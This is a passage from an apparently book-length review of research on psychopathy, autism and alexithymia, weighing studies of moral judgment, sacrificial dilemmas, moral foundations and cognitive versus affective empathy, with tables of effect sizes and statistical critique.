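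The results for the psychopaths as a group don't look much like those for patients with vmPFC damage, who differed from other people only on the personal scenarios. The psychopaths differed most clearly on the impersonal scenarios, some of which involve breaking rules, such as lying on a tax return. They may just have been more willing to break rules.

### Accidents

For *Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents*, Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) returned to the same prison and used the kind of stories that the vmPFC patients had judged, such as the one about the poisoned coffee. In the accidental version, Grace takes the poison from a container labelled "sugar". Twenty psychopaths and 25 other inmates rated the acts on the same scale, on which 7 means permissible.

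| What happened | Psychopaths | Other inmates |
|---|---|---|
| She meant harm and caused it | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| She meant harm but caused none | 2.40 | 2.41 |
| She meant no harm but caused it | 4.63 | 3.84 |
| She neither meant nor caused harm | 6.17 | 6.02 |

The groups differed only over accidents, which the psychopaths judged more leniently. Young and colleagues suggest that most people blame Grace a little because her friend's death upsets them, even though she had no way of knowing she would cause it. They suggest that psychopaths are less upset by the death, so they judge her by her belief that she was doing no harm.

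This explanation predicts that psychopaths will also see less difference between a murder that succeeds and one that fails. However, both groups rated the successful murder about one point worse than the failed one. Ratings so close to the bottom of the scale may have left no room for the groups to differ, but the study found no sign of a difference.

The evidence that psychopaths judge accidents differently is weak (P = 0.05). The psychopaths were more lenient in 37 of the 48 stories, so a few odd stories can't explain the difference, but their ratings all came from the same 20 men. Inmates with middling PCL-R scores rated accidents much like low scorers. Many of the men had probably taken part in the dilemma study too, since both papers describe 64 inmates from the same prison. The researchers recruited only white men because earlier findings about the emotions of white psychopathic inmates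 had not replicated among Black inmates.

Even if the finding is real, calling it a deficit is odd, because Grace did nothing wrong and the psychopaths came closer to saying so on this question. The vmPFC patients, by contrast, were lenient about failed attempts at murder but not about accidents. Researchers attribute both results to weak emotion, with the patients reacting weakly to the bad intention and the psychopaths to the bad outcome. Both explanations could be true, but then we can't predict which verdicts will change just from knowing that a person has reduced emotion. We also need to know what the person fails to react to.

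### Women in prison

Nearly all the offenders in this research are men, but Harenski, Edwards and colleagues (2014), in *Neural correlates of moral and non-moral emotion in female psychopathy*, studied 157 women in prison. In a brain scanner, the women looked at photographs, such as one of a drunk driver, and rated how serious a moral transgression each one showed.

Their ratings were almost uncorrelated with their PCL-R scores (every correlation was below 0.09). The sample was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.22 or more, so this null result is more informative than Cima's.

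The scans did show less activity in the right amygdala when women with higher scores saw unpleasant pictures. Pictures of moral transgressions, compared with equally unpleasant pictures that had no moral content, also produced less activity in these women in a region involved in working out what other people think. But the weaker amygdala response was associated with the impulsive and antisocial traits on the checklist, not the callous and manipulative ones. If the response reflects feeling for other people, we would expect it to be weaker in women with the callous and manipulative traits instead.

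The ratings are a problem for Larsen's claim that dulled emotions make moral judgments weaker. These women rated degrees of wrongness, and the more psychopathic ones didn't give lower ratings. The Wisconsin men also rated intentional harm as harshly as other inmates did. Larsen could answer that the women were reporting how seriously people generally take drunk driving. He could also point out that their average PCL-R score was only 18.7, so most of them were not psychopaths.

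### Do psychopaths have different moral values?

Psychopaths might agree that hitting people is wrong and still give less weight to preventing harm than other people do. Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011), in *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, gave 222 male offenders a questionnaire about five moral domains: preventing harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. The more psychopathic men gave less support to preventing harm and to fairness, but their support for the other three domains was no lower.

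That is roughly what Blair's theory predicts. Someone who isn't troubled by other people's distress has less reason to care about harm but can still think that people should obey their superiors. An earlier online study of more than 2,000 people found the same pattern.

The pattern became less clear with more studies. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled the results of six studies. People with more psychopathic traits cared less about harm and fairness, but they also cared less about purity and authority, and these links were almost as strong as the one for fairness. Only loyalty showed no significant link. So psychopathic people may care less about most moral values, with perhaps a slightly larger reduction for harm.

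Some of the link between psychopathy and less concern about harm may come from overlap between the questionnaires. Some psychopathy scales include questions about whether people are selfish and uncaring, and people who say yes are unlikely to say on another questionnaire that compassion is very important to them.

Marshall and colleagues compare these differences to differences in taste, such as preferring sweet food to salty, and don't count them as a moral deficit. The comparison seems reasonable for purity or loyalty, which ordinary people disagree about a great deal. It is less convincing for harm, because a person who doesn't see why suffering matters seems to have missed something about morality.

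### How small are the differences?

The main part of the same meta-analysis covered sacrificial dilemmas and Kohlberg-style tests of moral reasoning. It combined 27 samples from 23 studies, with 4,376 people in all. The overall correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment was 0.14.

That is a small effect. If you chose two people at random and bet that the more psychopathic one would approve of more sacrifices, you would win about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if psychopathy made no difference. The last column below gives the same figure for each measure, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

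| What psychopathic traits go with | Size of correlation | How often the bet wins |
|---|---|---|
| Approving of more sacrifices | 0.16 | 55% |
| Less mature moral reasoning | 0.10 (not significant) | 53% |
| Caring less about harm | 0.26 | 58% |
| Caring less about fairness | 0.17 | 55% |
| Caring less about purity | 0.15 | 55% |
| Caring less about authority | 0.14 | 54% |
| Caring less about loyalty | 0.07 (not significant) | 52% |

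Even these figures may be too high. The average correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones. The difference was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.06), and other checks found no clear sign of publication bias. Still, researchers often don't publish studies that find nothing, which is a reason to trust the published average a little less.

The correlations behind this average also varied widely, from −0.41 in an unpublished study of 90 offenders to 0.67 in a study of 24 men. Small studies vary a lot by chance, but not this much, so some of the studies must have been measuring different things.

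### Interviews and questionnaires

The studies measured psychopathy in different ways. Going by the samples that Marshall and colleagues list, only about 340 of the 4,376 people were assessed with a version of Hare's checklist. Most of the others filled in questionnaires about themselves.

For sacrificial dilemmas, the average correlation was 0.19 in the two samples that used the PCL-R interview, Cima's and the one from Wisconsin. With only 80 men in the two samples combined, that isn't significant. The Self-Report Psychopathy Scale, a popular questionnaire, gave a correlation of 0.30 across four samples, while the Levenson scale gave 0.06 across eight. The interview's result therefore falls between those of two questionnaires that are supposed to measure the same trait. We can't tell from this whether interviews and questionnaires give different answers, but the choice of questionnaire clearly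 matters.

Each method can also inflate the link. The PCL-R gives points for juvenile delinquency and for committing many kinds of crime, so a man can score as a psychopath partly because of how he has behaved. In *An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment*, Marshall, Watts and colleagues (2017) therefore gave 191 students two questionnaires, one of which hardly mentions crime. Of the ten correlations between psychopathic traits and approval of sacrifices, only one, of 0.15, was statistically significant, and one in ten could easily be luck. But the students' answers were not very consistent across dilemmas, which would make any real link harder to find. The meta-analysis already includes these students, so they don't add to its evidence.

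Total psychopathy scores may hide effects that cancel out. In *Rational, emotional, or both?*, Hauser, Neumann and colleagues (2021) gave 60 offenders sacrificial dilemmas, once in the usual form and once in a form that made the emotions more salient. Different components of psychopathy predicted opposite decisions. In an unpublished study of 29 violent offenders, men with shallower emotions appealed to advanced moral principles more often, while impulsive and antisocial men did so less often. The sample is too small to settle much, but the result for shallow emotions is the opposite of what we would expect if they damaged moral reasoning.

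### Norms, consequences and what society accepts

Studies that used the CNI model have more consistent results. *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment* reports a preregistered study of 443 people. Psychopathy was associated with weaker sensitivity to norms, but it wasn't reliably associated with sensitivity to consequences or a preference for inaction. So when psychopathic people approve of sacrificing someone, it doesn't seem to be because they are especially keen to save lives.

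The researchers measured four facets of psychopathy and found that weaker sensitivity to norms was specifically linked to two of them, the interpersonal facet, which includes manipulating people, and the affective facet, which includes callousness. The link to the affective facet fits sentimentalism, but the link to the interpersonal facet gives it less support, since manipulating people isn't itself a lack of emotion.

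*Do High Psychopaths Care More about Moral Consequences than Low Psychopaths* found the same pattern in a sample of 869 people in China. The usual "yes" score correlated only weakly with psychopathy (0.12). When the researchers scored the two inclinations separately, psychopathy went with a weaker deontological inclination (−0.15) and had practically no link to the utilitarian one (−0.02). The paper concludes that highly psychopathic people prefer utilitarian judgments, but it would be more accurate to say that they object a little less to breaking norms.

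People with more psychopathic traits also seem to object less when somebody else breaks moral rules. In *When the killing has been done*, participants judged people who had already killed someone as a means to an end. Those with more psychopathic traits considered all such killings more appropriate, especially when the killer wanted to save others, but they also expressed more understanding for selfish killers. Because they were judging other people's actions, their answers can't just reflect frankness about what they would do themselves.

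Psychopathic people might know the norms and reject them, or they might misunderstand them. The online study in *Beyond Trolleyology* compared people's own views with what they thought society accepts. Its results suggested a bit of both, which counts against the simple version of Cima's slogan. But people tend to assume that others share their opinions. Someone who sees little wrong with a killing may guess that society doesn't mind it much either, and his indifference would then look like ignorance of the norms.

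### Why do the studies disagree?

Small samples explain a good deal of the conflict. If the true correlation is 0.16, researchers need about 300 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Cima's study had perhaps a one in six chance. Most studies like that would miss the effect, and the few that reached significance would greatly overestimate it. The offender studies fit this pattern fairly closely.

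So we should be careful with the 2020 review by Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths, which concludes that clinically diagnosed psychopaths are as capable of moral judgment as controls. If psychopaths had no moral understanding, that should have shown up even in small studies. The null results are therefore good evidence that psychopaths have some moral understanding, but poor evidence that they don't differ from controls. This matters for the debate about emotion because a weak effect would trouble hardly anyone who thinks emotion merely influences moral verdicts.

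Strategic answering probably explains less. Cima's team tried to check for it by also asking how important it is to keep promises and not to steal. The psychopaths gave about the same answers as the others, but they could still have been lying, because a man who wanted to look reformed would also say these things were important. The forced-choice format of *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* was a better way to check.

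If offenders were hiding a large difference, though, it should show up among students and anonymous volunteers, who have much less to gain by lying. The meta-analysis found no significant difference between offender samples and others, and the effects among volunteers are small too. The Wisconsin psychopaths also said yes to more harmful acts than the other inmates did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were trying to make a good impression.

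Lying could still hide a difference in how psychopaths judge plain wrongs like poisoning a friend, where everyone knows which answer looks good. The Wisconsin study found no difference there, only over accidents, where it's hard to guess what a researcher wants to hear. But an honest psychopath who had learned the ordinary rules would give the same answers as one who was lying, so asking more people to rate a poisoning won't tell us which explanation is right.

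## Do psychopathy and autism affect opposite kinds of empathy?

One view is that autistic people struggle with cognitive empathy but have normal affective empathy, and that psychopaths show the reverse pattern. An autistic man who makes a hurtful joke may not notice that he has upset anyone, but may feel terrible when he finds out, whereas a psychopath may notice at once and not mind. If this view is right, the two groups form a double dissociation, and comparing their moral judgments could help show what each kind of empathy contributes.

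In *Responding to the emotions of others*, Blair (2005) argued for this view from earlier studies of each group, and he defended it again in 2008. Three of the four studies that had tested whether psychopaths can work out what others think found nothing wrong, and the fourth used an unusual rating scale. But psychopaths had weaker bodily responses to sad faces, and nearly every study found them worse at recognising fearful ones. They had no trouble recognising angry, happy or surprised faces, which suggested that their problem was specific to other people's distress.

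Blair was less confident about autism. Many studies had found that autistic people have difficulty working out what others think, but he thought it unclear whether they also respond less to others' emotions. For example, autistic children often did badly at recognising facial expressions, but usually not when researchers compared them with children of the same verbal mental age. Blair called the evidence for an emotional deficit weak, but a double dissociation requires positive evidence that autistic people's affective empathy is normal.

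### Boys with psychopathic tendencies and autistic boys

Jones, Happé and colleagues (2010) describe their study, *Feeling, caring, knowing*, as the first direct comparison of the two groups. They tested 96 English boys aged 9 to 16. Twenty-one had psychopathic tendencies, meaning their teachers rated them high for both bad conduct and callousness. Another 21 had a diagnosis of autism, 23 had conduct problems without the callousness, and 31 were comparison boys from ordinary schools.

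To measure affective empathy, the researchers asked the boys to imagine hurting another boy and to rate how much they would care about various consequences, including his feelings. The boys also rated how much fear, guilt, disgust or embarrassment they would feel in other situations, such as making fun of a quiet girl until she cried. The stories explicitly described the other person's feelings, so a boy who was bad at guessing them could still answer.

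Two other tasks measured cognitive empathy. In one, a boy hides chocolate from a girl without knowing that she is watching through the window, and participants had to say where the boy thinks she will look for it. In the other, participants described cartoons in which two triangles move as if, for example, one were tricking the other.

The boys with psychopathic tendencies reported less concern for a victim's feelings than the comparison boys did, at least when they imagined having hurt him to get something they wanted. They also expected to feel less bad about their behaviour than the autistic boys did. The autistic boys' answers were similar to the comparison boys'. The table gives average scores on some of the other measures.

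| Measure (maximum score) | Psychopathic tendencies | Autism | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear they would feel (4) | 2.28 | 3.09 | 2.90 |
| Guilt they would feel (4) | 2.89 | 3.43 | 3.35 |
| Chocolate story (14) | 14.00 | 13.2 | 13.93 |
| Seeing intentions in the triangles (20) | 12.26 | 11.19 | 13.75 |

The difference in fear was significant, but the difference in guilt was not (P = 0.08). The boys with conduct problems but without callousness didn't differ from the comparison boys on any measure, so bad behaviour alone doesn't seem to explain the results.

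The findings about caring fit the double dissociation, but they depend on what boys said about themselves. A boy who wants to look tough will say he doesn't care about his victim, and the boys with psychopathic tendencies also valued being the boss more. Their teachers had already picked them out for seeming not to care.

The evidence that these boys read minds normally is weaker than it looks. They all got full marks on the chocolate story, but so did nearly everyone else, and a test that easy can't reveal a moderate weakness. On the harder triangles task, they scored closer to the autistic boys than to the comparison boys, whom they trailed by about 0.6 of a standard deviation. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but studies with groups this small would often miss a real difference of that size.

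### How well do psychopaths read other people?

Later meta-analyses suggest that psychopathic people have some trouble working out what others think and feel. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies in which a total of 7,463 people did tasks that tested this ability. People with more psychopathic traits did worse, whether the task was about thoughts or feelings, and whether researchers had measured psychopathy with a clinical checklist or a questionnaire. Manipulative and callous traits were linked to worse performance than impulsive and antisocial traits. We would expect the reverse if psychopathic people manipulated others by understanding them unusually well.

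Some of the tasks were poor tests of mind-reading. In the popular Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, people look at photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. Critics say the test mainly measures whether people can recognise emotional expressions. But the link with psychopathy remained when Song and colleagues left out tasks that people can do without working out anyone's mental state.

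*Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (Campos, Pasion and colleagues, 2022) pooled a much larger body of research, with 142,692 participants. The table below compares its results with those of *Empathy and Autism*, a single study in which autistic and non-autistic people described their own empathy. The effect sizes are differences in standard deviations. Each percentage is the chance that a random member of the group would score lower than a random member of its comparison group, again assuming scores follow a bell curve.

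| Group | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy |
|---|---|---|
| People high in psychopathy | −0.22 (56%) | −0.40 (61%) |
| Antisocial groups | −0.43 (62%) | −0.11 (53%) |
| Autistic people | −1.08 (78%) | −0.51 for negative emotions (64%), −1.03 for positive ones (77%) |

In psychopathy, the cognitive deficit is about half the size of the affective one, and both are modest. Campos and colleagues also found that callous traits correlated with lower cognitive empathy (about −0.26), while traits closer to antisocial behaviour had weaker links with both kinds of empathy. This suggests that antisocial behaviour isn't the only reason psychopaths read people badly, even though antisocial groups have a larger cognitive deficit.

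Psychopaths may have trouble mainly with understanding other people's feelings, rather than their thoughts. Burghart and Mier (2022), in *No feelings for me, no feelings for you*, describe a 2004 experiment in which Mairead Dolan and Rachael Fullam told offenders about social blunders. The offenders recognised and understood the blunders as well as other people did, but were worse at understanding how the people involved felt afterwards. That would explain why psychopaths do well on stories about hidden chocolate. But the 2023 meta-analysis found no such difference between tasks about thoughts and tasks about feelings, so this explanation is far from certain.

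### Can people describe their own empathy?

Burghart and Mier also pooled 72 articles that used self-report questionnaires. People with more psychopathic traits reported feeling less concern for others (r = −0.29), taking other people's perspectives less often (r = −0.22), and feeling slightly less distress when they saw someone suffer (r = −0.14).

Overlap between the questionnaires may inflate these links too. In the six samples that used a version of Hare's checklist, the interpersonal and affective traits had almost no link with self-reported concern (r = −0.02). This is odd, because one of those traits is a lack of empathy. But the estimate is imprecise, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.29 to 0.26.

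Offenders may be bad at describing their own empathy, or unwilling to describe it honestly. Burghart, Sahm and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy*, gave questionnaires to 50 patients in a German forensic hospital and 315 people outside it. The patients had far more psychopathic traits, but they reported about as much empathy as the other group once the researchers adjusted for age, sex and education. The patients' answers to the questions about concern were also so inconsistent with one another that the scale can hardly have measured anything well.

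These questionnaires ask what people usually do, whereas a task tests what they can do when they try. A man who never wonders what his wife is thinking might still guess correctly if someone paid him to, so a low questionnaire score doesn't prove that he lacks the ability.

### What happens when psychopaths are told to empathise?

In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues tested this difference between habit and ability. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes how they scanned people's brains while they watched clips of painful things happening to somebody's hand, and again while the same things were done to them, to compare the brain's responses to another person's pain and to one's own. When psychopaths simply watched the clips, the two responses overlapped less than in other people, but the overlap was about normal when the researchers told them to imagine what the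 person was feeling.

This suggests that psychopaths can respond to other people's pain but usually don't. Hauser and colleagues similarly note that psychopathic people take others' perspectives about as well as anyone else when a task requires it, but considerably worse when it doesn't. One proposed explanation is that psychopaths concentrate so narrowly on their goals that they ignore anything irrelevant to those goals, including a victim's distress. On this account, they respond when told to empathise because the instruction makes the distress relevant.

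Other scanning studies only partly agree. Burghart and Mier cite a 2017 study in which 22 parolees, including those with high scores on Hare's checklist, had more activity in areas linked to affective empathy when researchers told them to feel more concern for people in pain. But in a study of 121 prisoners by Jean Decety and colleagues, psychopaths still had less brain activity than others when asked to imagine another person's pain. They responded normally only when they imagined the pain as their own. So instructions probably help, but it isn't clear that they remove the difference.

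It is also uncertain what the scans measured. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* treats Meffert's result as evidence about *understanding* another person's feelings, but calls this reading somewhat speculative. The same brain activity might mean that a psychopath shared the pain, or only that he worked hard to imagine it.

If he did share it, psychopaths' ordinary answers in moral judgment studies are harder to interpret. Asking whether it is wrong to poison a friend encourages people to think about the friend, and might work like Meffert's instruction. A psychopath could then answer with more feeling than he has in daily life, where nobody prompts him, and his answer would be poor evidence that people can judge without emotion.

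### Do autistic people share other people's feelings?

Researchers consistently find lower cognitive empathy in autistic people, according to *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress*. But some studies report a deficit in affective empathy, while others find normal or even heightened responses.

Part of the reason is that researchers measure different things. Some measure concern for the other person, some measure the observer's own distress, and some add the two together. A person can have a lot of one and little of the other. Someone who panics when a friend cries and has to leave the room is strongly affected by her distress, but may look as if he doesn't care.

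Even the kind of emotion that autistic people have trouble sharing varies from study to study. In *Empathy and Autism*, autistic participants reported sharing other people's positive feelings much less than non-autistic participants did, with a smaller difference for negative feelings. *Affective and cognitive empathy in adolescents with autism spectrum disorder*, which used a test instead of a questionnaire about everyday life, found lower affective empathy for negative emotions and no significant difference for positive ones. Autistic people also varied more than others in how far they said they shared feelings, so some could have exceptionally strong affective empathy even though the average is lower. Many autistic people also have alexithymia, which could affect both their reports of what they feel and their moral judgments.

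The claim that autism impairs cognitive empathy is open to a different objection. In 2012 the autistic sociologist Damian Milton described a "double empathy problem", in which autistic and non-autistic people misread each other because they experience and express things differently. Most tests mark autistic people down for misreading non-autistic people but don't test how well non-autistic people read autistic people.

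In the study by Jones and colleagues, teachers rated the autistic boys as more callous than the comparison boys, yet the autistic boys said they would care about a victim just as much. The boys might have been wrong about themselves, but the teachers might also have mistaken an unusual manner for indifference.

Milton's argument is most convincing for tests that use faces or conversations, and less so for the chocolate story, where the right answer depends on who saw what and not on how anyone expresses themselves. To test the argument properly, researchers would have both groups judge what autistic and non-autistic people think or feel. If he is right, each group should do better with its own members. Even if he is, an autistic person who lives mostly among non-autistic people would misread others more often than non-autistic people do, and could still hurt them by accident.

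### Do psychopaths know what they feel?

Psychopathic people also report slightly more alexithymia than others. Burghart and Mier found an average correlation of 0.21 between the two traits across 24 samples, so the more psychopathic of two random people would have more trouble identifying and describing their own feelings about 57% of the time. The correlation was stronger in samples with more women.

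The link between alexithymia and psychopathy was also stronger for the anxious, impulsive kind of psychopathy (a correlation of 0.43 on one questionnaire) than for the cold, manipulative kind (0.28). So alexithymia doesn't seem to be just another name for the shallow emotions of the classic psychopath. In the few samples assessed with Hare's checklist, neither of the checklist's two main groups of traits was significantly linked to overall alexithymia.

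This makes psychopaths' reports of their emotions harder to interpret. A man who says he felt nothing when his victim cried might have had no reaction, or might have had one he couldn't identify. The weak bodily responses Blair cites suggest that psychopaths' reactions really are reduced, because an emotion can make a person sweat even if he can't identify it.

Some psychologists think people use their knowledge of their own feelings to understand other people's, so alexithymia would weaken empathy. The 2024 study by Burghart and colleagues fits this theory, because alexithymia statistically accounted for part of the link between psychopathy and low empathy in both samples. But participants filled in all the questionnaires at about the same time, and the results would look much the same if people with little interest in feelings gave low ratings to every question about their own or other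 people's feelings.

### How much of the double dissociation survives?

Psychopathic people have somewhat reduced cognitive empathy as well as reduced affective empathy, so psychopathy and autism do not affect strictly opposite kinds of empathy. The evidence that autistic people share others' feelings normally is also too mixed to establish that autism affects only cognitive empathy. The two conditions may have some problems in common. *Patterns of Contagious Yawning and Itching Differ Amongst Adults With Autistic Traits* lists difficulty in recognising emotional expressions among these shared problems, although Blair thought that autistic people's difficulty mostly disappeared in properly matched comparisons.

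The weaker claim that psychopathy mainly reduces affective empathy and autism mainly reduces cognitive empathy is more plausible. Differences in test difficulty alone couldn't produce this pattern. However, the autistic participants in *Empathy and Autism* reported almost as large a deficit in sharing positive emotions as in cognitive empathy, which doesn't fit the pattern.

Differences among autistic people also provide some evidence that the two kinds of empathy are separable. Jones and colleagues cite a 2006 study of autistic children who behaved antisocially. Those who also had psychopathic tendencies had trouble with both kinds of empathy, while the others had trouble only with cognitive empathy. So researchers can't tell from an autism diagnosis how much a person feels for others. To learn how empathy affects moral judgment, they need to measure both kinds in each participant.

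## Does alexithymia explain differences in autistic people's moral judgments?

Some autistic people respond to other people's emotions much as anyone else does, and others respond much less. In *Mixed emotions*, Bird and Cook (2013) explain this with the alexithymia hypothesis. They argue that autism causes social difficulties but not emotional ones, and that researchers find emotional difficulties in autistic groups because many people in those groups also have alexithymia.

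The hypothesis could apply to moral judgment too. If an autistic man sees little wrong with frightening someone, it might be because he can't identify his own fear. An autistic person without alexithymia would then judge the same act as most people do. Two small studies have tested this idea, with conflicting results.

### How many autistic people have alexithymia?

Researchers usually estimate that about half of autistic people have alexithymia. Kinnaird, Stewart and Tchanturia (2019), in *Investigating alexithymia in autism*, reviewed studies that used the Toronto Alexithymia Scale. Nine of them, with about 230 autistic participants in total, reported how many people scored above the cut-off for alexithymia. On average, 49.93% of autistic people and 4.89% of non-autistic people did. The non-autistic figure is lower than the usual estimate of about 10% for the general population, so the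 true gap may be smaller than the one in these studies.

Chalghaf, Chokri and colleagues (2026), in *Alexithymia in neurodevelopmental populations*, still rely on that estimate and report that individual studies range from 33% to 63%. *Alexithymia in Adult Autism Clinic Service-Users* gives higher figures, 55.7% to 66.2%, for autistic adults at specialist clinics. Chalghaf and colleagues also question how well the Toronto scale works for autistic people, partly because general distress might raise their scores.

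### Testing the hypothesis with matched groups

Bird and Cook's best evidence comes from studies of emotion recognition and empathy. In one experiment, people looked at faces that blended two emotions, such as anger and disgust, and said which emotion they saw. People with more alexithymia labelled the faces less consistently, although they could tell two expressions apart. Once the researchers took alexithymia into account, autism made no difference. In a brain-scanning study, alexithymia predicted how strongly people responded to a loved one's pain, and autism made no difference beyond that.

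Studies of younger people are less clear. Speyer, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Alexithymia and Autistic Traits as Contributing Factors to Empathy Difficulties*, found that alexithymia predicted children's empathy better than autistic traits did, but only 5 of their 64 children were autistic. In contrast, *No association between alexithymia and emotion recognition or theory of mind*, a study of adolescents, found that autistic traits went with difficulty in recognising emotions and that alexithymia didn't account for the link. But the study relied on parents' reports, and parents may not know whether teenagers can identify their own feelings.

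Simply comparing autistic and non-autistic people can't test the hypothesis, because the autistic group will usually include far more people with alexithymia. Bird and Cook therefore recommend matching the groups for alexithymia, just as researchers match them for age and IQ. Suppose each group contains ten people with alexithymia and ten without. If the autistic group still makes different moral judgments, alexithymia can't be the whole explanation.

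If the groups make the same judgments, that only partly supports the hypothesis. Alexithymia must also affect judgments within the autistic group, because otherwise it can't explain why some autistic people judge unusually.

Matching groups on alexithymia may also produce a comparison group quite unlike the general population. Few non-autistic people have alexithymia, and those who do are more likely than others to have anxiety, an eating disorder or a drug problem.

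### Alexithymia in people without autism

The hypothesis would be of little use here unless alexithymia affects moral judgment. Indrajeet Patil and Giorgia Silani tested whether it does in *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*. In their study, 331 Italian speakers filled in online questionnaires about alexithymia and empathy. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how morally appropriate it would be to push the man off the footbridge and to divert toxic fumes from a hospital room with five patients to a room with one.

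People with more alexithymia rated the push as more appropriate. Each extra point on the Toronto scale raised the odds of a higher rating by 2.5%, so a difference of 20 points would multiply the odds by about 1.6. Most people still disapproved, and the average rating was only 2.5.

The link with alexithymia was nearly as strong for the fumes (1.7% per point) as for the push, though it just missed statistical significance (P = 0.058). Patil and Silani had expected a link only for the push, because hitting a switch is less upsetting. The results therefore only weakly support the idea that alexithymia works by reducing horror at hurting someone directly.

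Their explanation is that people with alexithymia feel less concern for the victim. They did report less empathic concern, and people with less concern approved of the push more. But this seems to account for only about a tenth of the link between alexithymia and approval. Someone one standard deviation higher in alexithymia would be expected to rate the push about 0.015 standard deviations higher because of reduced concern. Everyone also answered the questions in a single session, so the study can't show that alexithymia or low concern led to anything, despite its title.

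Patil and Silani suggested that alexithymia might explain an earlier result by Ezequiel Gleichgerrcht and colleagues, who found that autistic adults were more willing than others to push the man. Gleichgerrcht's team attributed this to poor perspective-taking. But they used only one dilemma of each type, so the result may not apply to sacrifices in general.

### What is it acceptable to say to someone?

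Brewer, Marsh and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Autism Spectrum Disorder and Alexithymia on Judgments*, tested the hypothesis by comparing 25 autistic adults with 22 non-autistic adults of similar age, sex and IQ. They had started with 24 non-autistic people and removed two to make the groups' alexithymia scores more alike. The autistic group still averaged 56 on the Toronto scale and the non-autistic group 50, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

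Participants read 100 statements, 20 for each of five emotions, including "I bought you a present" (happiness), "I could easily hurt you" (fear) and "I broke your phone on purpose" (anger). They rated how acceptable it would be to say each one to another person, from 1 (never) to 4 (always). They also read the statements again and chose which of the five emotions each one made them feel.

The researchers combined the ratings into a single score, which was higher for people who were more accepting of upsetting statements and less accepting of pleasant ones.

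| Result | Autistic group | Non-autistic group |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1.79 | 1.92 |
| Correlation between alexithymia and this score | −0.05 | 0.72 |
| Correlation between unusual choices of emotion and this score | 0.09 | 0.74 |

The two groups' average scores did not differ significantly. Among non-autistic people, those with more alexithymia thought it more acceptable to say frightening, sad, disgusting or angry things. This held after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, depression and anxiety. Among autistic people, alexithymia had almost no relationship with the ratings, and the difference between the two correlations was significant (P = 0.002).

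Brewer and colleagues say their results partly supported the alexithymia hypothesis, which seems generous. The groups gave similar ratings, as the hypothesis predicts, but alexithymia made no detectable difference among the autistic participants. Taken at face value, this means if some autistic people's moral judgments are unusual, alexithymia isn't the reason.

Their own explanation is that the two groups used different strategies. Non-autistic people consulted their emotional reaction to a statement, so those who were bad at identifying emotions gave unusual ratings. Autistic people may have relied on social rules they had learned, such as "don't threaten people", which a person can apply without knowing how the threat makes them feel.

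The autistic participants' alexithymia scores varied less (a standard deviation of 10.3, compared with 16.0), but this seems to explain only part of the difference between the groups' correlations. A smaller spread makes a correlation harder to find, but if alexithymia had the same effect in both groups, the correlation should have fallen from 0.72 to about 0.55, not to zero. Because there were only 25 autistic participants, their true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.44 to 0.35, so alexithymia might still have had a moderate effect on their ratings.

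The task also may not measure moral judgment. Saying "I never wash my hands" is bad manners at worst, and "I do not want to be friends any more" might be the honest thing to say. The results reflect people's willingness to upset others in conversation, which is only loosely related to whether they think stealing or killing is wrong.

### Can two traits cancel each other out?

Patil, Melsbach and colleagues (2016), in *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments*, returned to sacrificial dilemmas. They analysed the answers of 15 autistic and 16 non-autistic adults in Vienna. This time the groups weren't matched for alexithymia. Seven of the autistic participants scored above the cut-off, and none of the others did.

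Each person responded to six dilemmas like the footbridge case, six like the switch case and six non-moral ones. They said whether they would perform the act, not whether they thought it was acceptable.

The groups did not differ significantly. On dilemmas like the footbridge, autistic participants said yes 13% of the time and the comparison group 25%, a difference in the opposite direction from Gleichgerrcht's result. The autistic participants found every type of scenario more emotionally arousing, including non-moral ones about shopping and travel. They reported much more personal distress in tense social situations than the comparison group did, but about as much concern for other people.

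Patil and colleagues predicted that alexithymia would make autistic people more willing to sacrifice someone because they would feel less concern for the victim. They also predicted that more severe autistic traits would make people less willing, because the situation would distress them and they would not want to be involved. The two effects could cancel out.

The table shows how this could happen, using made-up numbers in which alexithymia raises approval of a sacrifice by 20 percentage points and autism lowers it by 10.

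| | Without alexithymia | With alexithymia |
|---|---|---|
| Non-autistic people | 30% | 50% |
| Autistic people | 20% | 40% |

If half of the autistic group has alexithymia, the group averages 30%, the same as a comparison group with no alexithymia. A researcher who compared only these averages would conclude that autism makes no difference. The autistic average would be 33% in a clinic sample where two thirds have alexithymia, and 27% in a sample where one third do. Different studies could therefore find autistic people more or less "utilitarian" just because alexithymia was more common in some samples than in others. Matching the groups for alexithymia would reveal the 10-point difference.

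To check whether something like this had happened, Patil and colleagues used regression, a method that estimates the effect of one trait while holding others constant. Among the autistic participants, alexithymia predicted more willingness to sacrifice someone (standardised coefficient 0.84, P = 0.006), and autistic traits predicted less (−0.70, P = 0.019).

Those are very large effects. Yet the simple correlation between alexithymia and willingness was only about 0.25 and wasn't significant (P = 0.38), according to Patil, Melsbach and colleagues' *Supplementary data*. Statisticians call this suppression, because one trait hides the effect of another until the analysis adjusts for it. With just two predictors, the relationship is:

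simple correlation = effect of alexithymia + (effect of autistic traits × correlation between the two traits)

If the two traits correlated at 0.85, for example, this would give 0.84 − 0.70 × 0.85, or about 0.25. The actual analysis also adjusted for age, gender and depression, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

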